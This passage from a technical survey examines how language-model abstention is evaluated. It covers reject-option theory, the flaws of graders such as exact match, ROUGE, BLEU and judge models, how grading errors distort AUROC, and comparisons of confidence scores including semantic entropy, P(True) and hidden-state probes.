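| Ordinary classifier trained on the verdicts, tuned threshold | 64.4% | 5.1% |
| The editing model's own score, tuned threshold | 40.5% | 5.8% |
| Perfect ranking | 93.6% | 5.0% |

Mohri and colleagues report a 5.1% error rate at 90.6% coverage in their discussion, but 5.5% in their detailed results. Either way, the rejector released far more edits than the alternatives at a similar error rate.

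The result is weaker when measured by the loss the rejector was trained to reduce. At c = 0.05, its average loss was 0.05 × 0.119 + 0.051 × 0.881, or about 0.051, while withholding every edit would give 0.05. A rejector does better than withholding every edit only if its error rate on the edits it releases is below c, and this one's was slightly above. At c = 0.07, its average loss was 0.056, clearly less than the 0.07 for withholding everything or the 0.11 for releasing everything. In this experiment, c was more useful for moving along the risk-coverage curve than as a literal penalty for withholding an edit.

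How the 761 edits are counted matters more than any of these differences. If they counted as errors, the untouched model's error rate would be 49%, and even a perfect ranking could release only 54% of all edits at a 5% error rate.

Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a threshold on the predictor's score is generally suboptimal when the predictor is not optimal. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that a threshold on the prediction's true expected loss is optimal for any fixed predictor. The two results are compatible because the score may not put inputs in the same order as the expected loss, though it does for an optimal classifier with exact posteriors and a zero-or-one loss.

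Suppose a model gives a score of 0.9 to all its edits of sentences about people and places, but 95% of the edits about people are acceptable and only 70% of those about places. The two kinds are equally common, and the loss c from withholding an edit is 0.2. Any threshold on the score must release both kinds, for an average loss of 0.175, or withhold both, for a loss of 0.2. A rejector that also takes the sentence as input can release only the edits about people, for an average loss of 0.125.

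The same approach extends to partial credit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes how to use regression on graded examples to train a score that predicts each output's loss. For text, someone would still have to define the loss. A grader would then assign each answer a loss between 0 and 1, and the system would withhold answers whose predicted loss exceeded c.

### Whether the theorem or the loss is at fault

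A defender of the theory can point out that the theorem holds in all these examples, because it allows any bounded loss and a vaguer answer is just one more action to compare. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) applies this approach to free text. It defines the utility of a generated response as its similarity to the true response, using a measure that takes little computation. The model's own distribution represents belief about the true response, and the best text is the one with the highest expected utility. A system can estimate that utility by sampling responses and averaging each candidate's similarity to the samples. If abstaining has a fixed utility, the reject rule follows.

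This objection is right about the theorem. The proof compares expected losses at one input, and it works equally well for labels and paragraphs. A system cannot compare every possible text, but it can compare the candidates it has generated and abstain if none is good enough.

In this set-up, the developer must supply a trustworthy distribution and a suitable measure of similarity. The model that confidently names Mercury as the hottest planet does not have a trustworthy distribution. When the request is for a prime below 12, exact matching is an unsuitable measure because it gives each of the five correct answers an expected utility of only 0.2. A developer could define any two of these primes as fully similar, but that would mean writing the set of acceptable answers into the measure by hand.

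Classifiers also need a loss, but theirs is much easier to specify. A system that recognises ten digits needs at most a hundred losses, one for each pair of true and predicted digits, plus a rejection cost. For free text, the developer needs a function that assigns a loss to any text a model might write. The rejection cost must also be on the same scale as that loss, which is hard when errors and rejections have different physical units, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* notes they do in some applications.

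A developer can avoid setting an abstention cost by capping the selective risk and maximising coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that the best strategy still compares the expected loss with a threshold. But partial credit makes the cap harder to interpret. An average loss of 0.25 could mean that every list of four names contains one error, or that a quarter of the lists are entirely wrong. Coverage also becomes less informative, because a system that gives only the century in answer to every question about dates still has full coverage.

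Rough values are sometimes enough to decide whether to answer. For the painter, naming the decade beats abstaining as long as the penalty for an error is below 2.4, and naming the century beats abstaining up to a penalty of 9.7. The decision to answer is therefore fairly robust, even though changing the value of a century from 0.30 to 0.32 changes how specific the answer should be.

The difficulty is mostly in specifying the loss, as the objection claims, but a program usually has to calculate that loss for thousands of answers. If the answer key contains "1874" and the program accepts only an exact match, then "the 1870s" scores −1 every time, however much credit the developer thinks a decade deserves. The best policy under that grader is to guess a year or abstain.

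## Audits of how free-form answers are graded

Exact match is one of the methods researchers use to grade answers, and the others also have problems. Selective risk, the risk-coverage curve and the threshold that minimizes expected loss all depend on these grades, so grading errors carry over into each of them.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. To grade answers, 39% of the papers used judge models, 28% used word-overlap measures, 21% used exact or near-exact matching and 16% used embedding similarity. Only 9% used human graders. Of the 61 papers that relied on automatic grading, 14 checked the grader against human labels.

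### How each grader works

Suppose the question is "What causes scurvy?" and the reference answer is "vitamin C deficiency". If one model answers "a lack of vitamin C, usually after months without fresh food" and another answers "vitamin D deficiency", exact match marks both wrong, even though the first is correct.

Token F1 measures word overlap as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The correct answer has 11 words and shares two with the three-word reference, so its F1 is 4/14, or 0.29. The wrong answer has three words and also shares two, so it scores 0.67. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts, and its F1 version gives the same two scores here. Researchers grade answers by applying a cut-off to the score, often 0.3 or 0.5. The wrong answer passes at both, while the correct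 one fails. If the program drops the word "a" before counting, the correct answer scores 0.31 and passes at 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE at a cut-off of 0.3 with human labels on 200 answers and found that ROUGE missed many false answers. The sample deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and a judge model disagreed, so it does not give ROUGE's error rate on ordinary answers.

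ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared runs of up to four words. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that the widely used code returns zero for ROUGE-2 when either text has fewer than two words, and for BLEU when either has fewer than four. Our reference has three words, so even an exact copy of it gets a BLEU score of zero. Most reference answers in the question sets they examined have one or two words.

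| Grader | "a lack of vitamin C, usually after months without fresh food" | "vitamin D deficiency" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |
| Token F1 or ROUGE-L F1 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L recall (share of the reference covered) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.17 | 0 |
| BLEU, widely used code | 0 | 0 |
| Entailment in both directions | wrong | wrong |
| Reference follows from the answer | correct | wrong |

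Embedding similarity uses a trained network to turn each text into a list of numbers, then compares the lists. This helps with paraphrases because the texts need no words in common. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) switched to this kind of grader for a science quiz because the answer key listed options while the model wrote explanations, which made ROUGE-L unusable. But texts on the same topic tend to get similar lists, so "vitamin D deficiency" may score close to the reference. This method also needs a cut-off, and a good one is hard to find.

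A judge model receives the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs yes or no. The prompt determines what counts as correct. Ielanskyi and colleagues used one prompt in which the judge decides whether the answer means the same as the expected one, and a strict judge could output no because of the remark about fresh food. In their other prompt, the judge decides whether the answer is correct, with the reference as an example. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, instruct their evaluator to accept longer answers with extra explanation.

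A person would almost certainly accept the answer about fresh food, but people also disagree with each other on harder cases. In Ilia and Aziz's study, two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on trivia questions and 0.75 on ambiguous ones. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

### AUROC

Most of these audits measure the damage with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers released against the share of wrong answers released as the confidence threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ordering gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. About 60% of the papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey report AUROC.

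In the earlier example of ten ranked answers, the fourth, eighth and tenth are wrong. They form 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer ranks higher in 16 of them, so AUROC is 0.76. If the top answer is correct but unusually worded, and the grader marks it wrong, there are 24 pairs. The answer marked correct ranks higher in 13 of them, and AUROC falls to 0.54. If the grader makes the same mistake on the ninth answer instead, AUROC rises to 0.88.

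The same grading mistakes affect the decision to abstain. With a rejection cost of 0.2, the optimal policy was to release the top three answers. If the grader mistakenly marks the first one as incorrect, the optimal policy appears to be to release none.

### Random errors and biased errors

Ielanskyi and colleagues first consider a grader that flips each verdict at random with probability p. The effect on AUROC follows from comparing one answer marked correct with one marked wrong, assuming that half of all answers are truly correct. Here A is the true AUROC.

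- Both marks are right with probability (1 − p)², and the answer marked correct then ranks higher with probability A.
- Exactly one mark is right with probability 2p(1 − p). The two answers are then both correct or both wrong, so either is equally likely to rank higher.
- Both marks are wrong with probability p², and the answer marked correct ranks higher with probability 1 − A.

Adding these up gives

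measured AUROC = A × (1 − 2p) + p.

With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 as 0.66, so the better method's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same average shift, but adds that in the worst case a given number of errors can seriously distort the measured AUROC, whatever its starting value.

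The simple formula assumes that half the answers are correct, and it understates the effect of random grading errors when most of them are. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and the grader flips 10% of all verdicts. It marks 90 correct answers and 90 incorrect ones as wrong, so half the answers marked wrong are actually correct. A true AUROC of 0.80 would then be measured as about 0.65. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, four models had accuracies between 92% and 96% on a reading-comprehension set, so the formula would understate the effect there.

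Biased grading errors are worse because they can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) examines the case where the grader and the confidence score are both sensitive to the same irrelevant feature, with answer length as the main example. ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark long answers wrong, and string probability gives long answers low confidence, so the score appears to predict errors even when the answers marked wrong are correct.

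Suppose a confidence score depends only on length and ranks short answers above long ones. Of 100 short and 100 long answers, 60 of each are correct, so the score's true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 30 of the correct long answers wrong and makes no other mistakes, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65. Random grading errors would leave it at 0.5 on average.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence scores with seven graders on four question sets and four models. Answer length was competitive with the confidence scores under word-overlap and embedding graders, but came last under the judge models. They also collected four human labels for each of 450 answers. The judge models agreed best with people, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required every word of the reference. That rule is easy to exploit, because an answer that lists several guesses, such as "vitamin C deficiency, vitamin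 D deficiency or infection", passes if one of them matches the reference. For ROUGE-L F1 and one embedding grader, agreement with people depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied with the task and the model's wordiness.

Ilia and Aziz's results fit this account. They compared seven confidence scores in 12 pairings of a model with a question set, first using human labels and then using automatic graders of varying quality. In nine pairings, the best score by human labels was the model's stated confidence, its agreement with its own samples, or P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct when prompted to check it. Under the worst graders, those scores fell to an average rank between 4.4 and 6.4 out of seven. In the other three pairings, the best score was a form of string probability, and it kept an average rank between 1.2 and 2.1. Poor graders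 compare wording, and string probability also depends on wording. Each pairing had only 100 questions, though, so the ranking by human labels is uncertain.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also derive a formula for biased graders. It assumes that in a pair with one correctly marked and one mismarked answer, either is equally likely to rank higher. That holds only if right answers marked wrong have the same spread of confidence as other right answers, and likewise for wrong answers marked right. For the ten ranked answers with the first marked wrong, the formula gives 0.67, but the measured value is 0.54, because the mismarked answer ranks above every other correct one. The formula is therefore least accurate for the bias that Santilli and colleagues describe.

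### Choosing a favourable grader

Because many graders and cut-offs are in use, a researcher could pick whichever makes a new method look best. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could help. Their baseline was an average over several judge models. For each of 14 confidence scores, they searched for the grader and settings that most improved its rank. The table gives the share of question-answering tests in which each score reached the top three.

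| Confidence score | Average of judges | Chosen grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability in the answer | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Perplexity, a per-token form of string probability | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Answer length | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| String probability of the greedily generated answer | 0.375 | 0.688 |

The first score reached the top three four times as often when an adversarial search chose the grader, although neither the model nor the score had changed. These figures show how far a determined researcher could shift the rankings, not that anyone has done so. Answer length did better than semantic entropy even under the averaged judges, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under judge models. The two studies used different models and question sets. Length may also carry some real information, if models write more when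 they lack the answer.

Word-overlap measures and judge models also often graded the same answer differently, and on two of the question sets they produced different rankings of the confidence scores. The judge models' ranking was closer to those from ROUGE-2 and BLEU than to those from the other ROUGE versions. Ielanskyi and colleagues take this as a sign that judge models may be more reliable, but the evidence is weak because ROUGE-2 and BLEU give zero to most short answers.

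They address this by computing AUROC separately with several judge models and prompts and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than ten helped little. The judging for all their experiments cost about $40.

Averaging AUROC across judges makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the downward shift. If each judge flips 10% of verdicts at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes about 0.74 for every judge, and so for the average. If the judges' errors were independent, taking a majority vote of three judges before computing AUROC would cut the error rate to 2.8% and give an AUROC of 0.78. But judges of similar design probably make many of the same mistakes, and neither procedure removes a shared bias.

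### Faulty references and answers that are less specific

Some grading errors come from the answer key. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The correct answer is Donald Sutherland, but the key lists names for the Scottish district of Sutherland. Exact match would therefore accept "Sutherlandshire" and reject the actor's full name. Another question asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and the key has "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". A good judge model might override the key in both cases, but it is prompted to use the key.

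A correct reference answer can still be too narrow. Yona and colleagues point out that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly answer the question of when Barack Obama was born, but standard scoring compares answers with a reference at one level of detail. If the reference is the full date, "1961" gets a token F1 of 0.5, lower than the 0.67 for the wrong date "August 4, 1962". Requiring the answer to entail the reference also rejects "1961", because the year doesn't determine the day. Requiring the reference to entail the answer accepts "1961", but it also accepts "the twentieth century".

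Yona and colleagues found that combining sampled answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when graded with their multi-level keys, and by more for little-known people and places. Under the ordinary key, a system that gave a vaguer answer when unsure would have scored much lower.

A few tasks can be graded without a reference answer. Unit tests can check whether generated code does what the problem asks, and a simple program can check whether a text meets a formal requirement, such as a set number of words. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench for code and COLLIE for constrained text. On COLLIE, the approximate graders struggled to rank confidence scores as the exact check did, and only the largest judge models with an adapted prompt came close. Comparing an answer with a reference is the wrong test for such tasks, because two texts can meet the same requirement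 and have entirely different meanings. Exact checks remove grader error, apart from bugs that the unit tests miss. However, the confidence scores that did well on code were often different from those that did well on questions, so exact checks on code cannot show which score is best for trivia.

### Judges that can abstain

A judge model chooses between two labels, correct and wrong, so the classical reject option fits judging much better than it fits answering. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah et al.) applies it to a judge that receives a question and an answer but no reference. The judge outputs a verdict, and the probabilities of its "True" and "False" tokens give an uncertainty score. If the score is low enough, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the judge is still too uncertain, the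 system abstains and leaves the answer for a person. The method uses a labelled sample to set both uncertainty thresholds for a target error rate.

The tests covered four judges on 2,000 questions from each of four collections, and the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target throughout. Searching the web helped a great deal, raising one judge's coverage on NQ-Open from 7% to 82% at a target error rate of 20%.

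The error rate, however, depends on what counts as a correct verdict. Badshah and colleagues took this from one of three automatic graders that did see the reference: exact match, token F1 with a cut-off of 0.5, or a small judge model. On NQ-Open with a target of 15%, coverage was 0% with exact match and token F1, and 56% with the small judge. They attribute the gap to correct answers with unusual wording, which string matching counts as errors. This probably explains most of the gap, but the small judge comes from the same Qwen family as the judge it was checking in this test, and shared mistakes would also raise coverage.

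A similar method works for choosing the better of two responses. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) runs the judge with the responses in both orders, averages the two probabilities, and abstains when the average is close to one half. With a target error rate of 10%, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were errors. An error here means disagreement with a human preference, and the evaluation left out every pair that people had called a tie, where an abstaining judge would be most useful.

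When a judge can abstain, the answers it skips can change how well confidence scores appear to perform. If the judge skipped the fourth of the ten ranked answers, a confident error that might well concern an obscure topic, AUROC would rise from 0.76 to 0.93. The evaluation should therefore report how many answers the judge skipped, and ideally people should mark a sample of them.

### What agreement with human labels cannot establish

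The usual defence of judge models is that they agree with people. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) checked two graders on 240 randomly chosen replies, which could be correct, wrong or an abstention. A judge model matched the reference labels on 97.1% of them, and a rule that looks for accepted names and set phrases matched on 83.8%. On 60 other replies where the two graders disagreed, the judge matched the labels 86.7% of the time and the rule 10%. Switching to the rule changed the results of two of the study's planned tests. The judge was clearly the better grader, though the labels were not purely human because the second rater was a Claude model.

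High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all answers are correct. If 95 of 100 answers are correct, a grader that marks everything correct agrees with people 95% of the time and has a kappa of zero. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), two judge models from different families agreed on 92% to 99% of answers, but kappa ranged from 0.52 to 0.97 and was lowest where few answers were wrong.

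Agreement also does not distinguish wrongly rejected answers from wrongly accepted ones. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with one annotator on 96.5% of 200 free-form answers to questions about medical images. Nearly all its mistakes were rejections of answers that the annotator accepted. Such mistakes have a large effect on measured risk when true errors are rare. Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the judge catches all 20 but also rejects 30 correct ones. Agreement is 97%, but measured selective risk is 5% instead of 2%. At a rejection cost of 0.03 per withheld answer, the system should release these answers, but the measured risk would lead a developer to withhold them.

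Human labels are not always reliable either. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two reviewers re-examined summaries where language models and the original annotators disagreed about whether a claim was unsupported. The reviewers often sided with the models when the models gave reasons and pointed to the relevant text. The original labels probably contained errors, but the models' reasons may also have swayed the reviewers. In addition, re-examining only the disagreements can raise measured agreement with the models but never lower it.

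Santilli and colleagues advise rechecking a judge against human annotators for each new task. This check doesn't test whether the judge's standard suits the person asking. If the reference answer is a full date, annotators who require the same meaning would mark "1961" wrong. A judge could match them perfectly while rejecting an answer that would satisfy most people who asked the question.

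## Benchmark comparisons of confidence scores for generated answers

In a benchmark comparison of confidence scores, a language model answers a set of questions that have reference answers. Each method scores every answer, and a grader marks the answers correct or wrong. For each method, the researchers then sort the answers by score and plot selective risk against coverage. A method does well if wrong answers tend to get its lowest scores, but Santilli and colleagues found that changing the grader can change which method ranks best.

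Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) applied this approach to answers copied from a passage, using an error predictor based on simple features such as text length and the model's own probabilities. Jie Ren and colleagues (2022) extended it to summaries and translations, and found that the distance between a text and the model's training data, measured from the network's internal representations, predicted output quality. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) consider this distance impractical for large language models because their training data are too vast to characterise. They instead derive confidence from the model's assessment of its own answers.

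### How the scores work

The cheapest score needs only the probabilities that the model computed while writing. For an answer of l tokens y₁ … y_l to a question x, the length-normalised likelihood is

(1/l) × Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1)),

where the sum runs over the tokens. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean over tokens.

Semantic entropy takes more work. In Kuhn and colleagues' procedure, the model first writes several random answers to the same question, and fewer than 20 are often enough. A smaller model trained to recognise entailment then compares the answers in pairs and sorts them into clusters with the same meaning. If p(C|x) is the total probability of the answers in a cluster C, semantic entropy is

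−Σ p(C|x) log p(C|x),

where the sum runs over the clusters. Suppose the clusters for the scurvy question are vitamin C, vitamin D and infection, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.80, using natural logarithms. If all the samples agree, it is zero, which counts as the highest confidence. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model judged sameness of meaning correctly for 92.7% of them on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about passages.

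P(True), the model's own check of its answer, takes one extra prompt. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, takes the network's raw outputs, called logits, for the words "True" and "False" and computes

1 / (1 + exp(−(logit of True − logit of False))).

The score is the probability that the model would reply "True" if "True" and "False" were the only possible replies. Its weakness is that the model may be as wrong in judging its answer as it was in answering the question.

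Ren and colleagues also turn open questions into multiple choice. The model writes four answers, a program removes duplicates and labels the rest A, B, C and so on, and the model then picks a letter. This runs into three problems. The probability of a letter depends on its position in the list, so the researchers shuffle the list and average. Several candidates may be correct and split the probability between them, as the primes below 12 did, which makes scores hard to compare across questions. And if every candidate is wrong, the model still has to pick one, so they add the option "None of the above". Their final version uses the multiple-choice step only to select an answer ŷ, and then scores it by

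p(Yes | x, ŷ) − p(None of the above | x, candidates),

where the first term comes from a separate prompt about whether ŷ is correct.

Probes are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input, which are the lists of numbers the network computes between its input and its output. For a hidden state h, a typical probe computes the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to graded answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the state at the last token of an answer. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the state after the question, before the model has written anything. Probes take little compute to run, but they need access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers.

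### Results on short questions

Phillips and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a probe on TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither semantic entropy nor the probe is better for every model. The rank correlation between their scores was only 0.34 to 0.54, so they probably pick up different signs of error. A simple classifier that combined them usually beat either one alone. The clearest exception was a set of hard medical questions, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the combined classifier's results are slightly optimistic because it learned from the same examples as the probe.

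Self-assessment is even less consistent. Phalod tested five small models on two multiple-choice sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, replacing length-normalised likelihood with P(True) raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.886 and cut its AURC from 0.364 to 0.143. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the same model's AUROC rose much less, from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, which means it tended to assign "True" a higher probability for wrong answers than for right ones. Rewording the prompt as an audit raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620, from below the baseline to just above it.

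Ren and colleagues had models write free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions. They used each score both to select one of the four sampled answers to a question and to rank the selected answers across questions, so accuracy differs between the rows.

| Score | PaLM 2 accuracy | PaLM 2 AUROC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability | 48% | 0.398 | 67% | 0.405 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 53% | 0.501 | 67% | 0.421 |
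| Multiple choice | 58% | 0.532 | 72% | 0.480 |
| Yes or no on one answer | 59% | 0.738 | 68% | 0.485 |
| Multiple choice, then yes or no | 58% | 0.738 | 72% | 0.517 |

With "None of the above" added, the last method reached 0.753 on PaLM 2. For that model, asking about a single answer worked much better than string probability, which ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. For GPT-3, the same method did slightly worse than chance, and no method in the table scored above 0.517. The researchers could not test GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

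Confidence scores that require more computation do not always predict success better. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) measured how well several scores predicted which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. It used macro-F1, which averages accuracy-like scores for the two decisions, attempting the problem or passing it on. The lowest token probability in one answer scored 0.76, compared with 0.75 for semantic entropy and 0.78 for simple agreement, both of which needed five answers.

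### The same answer under different prompts

An answer's likelihood score depends on the prompt that precedes it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers and their grades fixed for five models on four question sets, and changed only the prompt under which they computed the length-normalised likelihood. The average AUROC was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the prompt that had originally produced the answers, in which the models were asked for a best guess and a probability.

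The probability that the models stated in words had an average AUROC of 0.702, which was higher than the likelihood score's under the bare question but lower under the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which score was better, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie under both prompts. The effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

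The average likelihood score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 between the two prompts, mostly because the second prompt asked for a short guess. After a bare question, a chat model would probably write a full sentence, so the single word "Paris" gets a low probability even if the model would name the right city. A threshold tuned under one prompt would be useless under the other. An image classifier's softmax score can't change with the wording of a prompt, because the image is the whole input.

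Earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better, and the choice of prompt may explain some of the disagreement. A weak likelihood baseline is hard to interpret if the study doesn't give the prompt.

### Unanimous wrong answers

Ma and colleagues found that nearly half of unanimous answers, those with a semantic entropy of zero, were wrong in some datasets, but that figure comes from the worst of four cases. Semantic entropy is the same for all of these questions, and the measure they report equals the share of correct answers when a score never varies, so their results imply the following error rates.

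| Model | Chinese SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

These figures imply a minimum selective risk, because all unanimous answers tie for the highest confidence and a threshold must release all of them or none. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, no threshold on semantic entropy could therefore be expected to bring the error rate below 25%. Phillips and colleagues observed such a minimum with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores could not reduce the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. Adding the probe lowered the minimum.

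Ma and colleagues' remedy, semantic energy, replaces probabilities with the logits of the chosen tokens, averaged over the answers in a cluster. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so their overall size may carry information that the probabilities lose. Among unanimous answers, semantic energy raised AUROC from 0.50, the value for a constant score, to between 0.59 and 0.67, so the ranking is still weak. Ma and colleagues also caution that ordinary training does not determine the scale of the logits.

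Probes look much stronger on questions where models repeat a popular falsehood. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, 0.64 for P(True) and 0.94 for a probe. Across the four models in this comparison, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy and from 0.80 to 0.94 for probes.

The probes' advantage in practice is probably smaller than this gap. The probes scored correct and incorrect answers supplied by the benchmark, not answers the models wrote themselves. The benchmark contains pairs of answers to the same question, and semantic entropy is a property of the question. If both answers in a pair get the same entropy, it cannot separate them, even if it separates easy questions from hard ones well. On three more ordinary question sets, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with Qwen2-7B, about the same as a simple classifier on the hidden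 states.

Probes also transfer badly between datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA and applied it to three other datasets, average AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. On another dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probe did worse than chance, while a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The hidden states evidently contained a signal of correctness on both datasets, but the weights that extracted it from one were nearly unrelated to those for the other. A developer would need graded answers to questions like those users will ask, which are hard to collect in advance for a general assistant.

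### Length

String probability falls as an answer gets longer, and the standard correction is to divide by length. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones. The assumption holds for only some tasks.

Ren and colleagues found that dividing the likelihood score by answer length raised PaLM 2's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.398 to 0.501. *TokUR* (2025) reports that the same division lowered AUROC on all three sets of mathematics problems it tested. A score based only on how short the solution was proved competitive on all three, which fits the fall in accuracy on longer solutions. In news summarization, however, Vashurin and colleagues found that longer summaries tended to score slightly better on an automatic measure of quality.

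Their own correction fits a straight line to the length trend and subtracts it. In the scurvy example, the negative log of the string probability was 0.15 for the three-token answer and 1.03 for the twenty-token one. Subtracting a line with a slope of 0.051 per token gives both answers the same corrected score.

The quality trend that the method adds back for summaries and mathematics comes from graded examples, so a biased grader can reintroduce the problem. If the grader marks long answers wrong because they share few words with a short reference, the fitted trend will link length to error even though the link comes only from the grading.

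### Accuracy and ranking in one number

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, so two scores with the same AUROC can give different error rates at the same coverage. Suppose two scores each rank the same ten answers, three of them wrong, from most to least confident. The first puts the errors in third, ninth and tenth place, and the second puts them in sixth, seventh and ninth. Both have an AUROC of 0.76. A system using the second score can release five answers without an error, compared with two for the first. At a coverage of 0.8, however, the first score gives one error in eight answers and the second gives two.

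The area under the risk-coverage curve reflects these differences to some extent, but it also reflects how often the model is right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two influences exactly. Compared with a starting model whose error rate is r₀, a system with coverage c has selective risk

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

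Here G_ans is the net number of errors the system has corrected, divided by the number of questions it answers, and G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. In the earlier example with errors in fourth, eighth and tenth place, the system releases seven answers and withholds two errors and one correct answer, so G_dis is 2/3. The formula gives 0.3/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × (2/3), or 0.14, as before. Correcting the one released error would reduce the risk to zero without changing what the system withholds.

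Zhang and colleagues averaged G_dis over three models and three sets of factual questions, with coverage matched to that of a model trained to abstain. Of the answers withheld using log-probability, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy. Both methods scored the same answers, so the whole difference comes from semantic entropy being better at identifying which ones to withhold.

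Comparisons between different models lack this safeguard. The table gives the values of several measures for three imaginary systems with many answers each.

| Measure | 92% accurate, random order | 60% accurate, perfect order | 60% accurate, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.094 | 0.400 |
| Excess AURC (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0 | 0.306 |
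| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| Prediction-rejection ratio | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system that rejects at random has a better AURC than the one with a perfect ranking because it makes so few errors at full coverage. The perfect ranker has the lower risk up to a coverage of 0.65, and the more accurate system has the lower risk above that. Excess AURC puts the perfect ranker first, but it gives very different values to the two systems that rank at random. For this reason, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) reports excess AURC alongside a measure of overall performance.

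AUGRC, the alternative in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, averages selective risk multiplied by coverage, which is the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. For accuracy a, it equals

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

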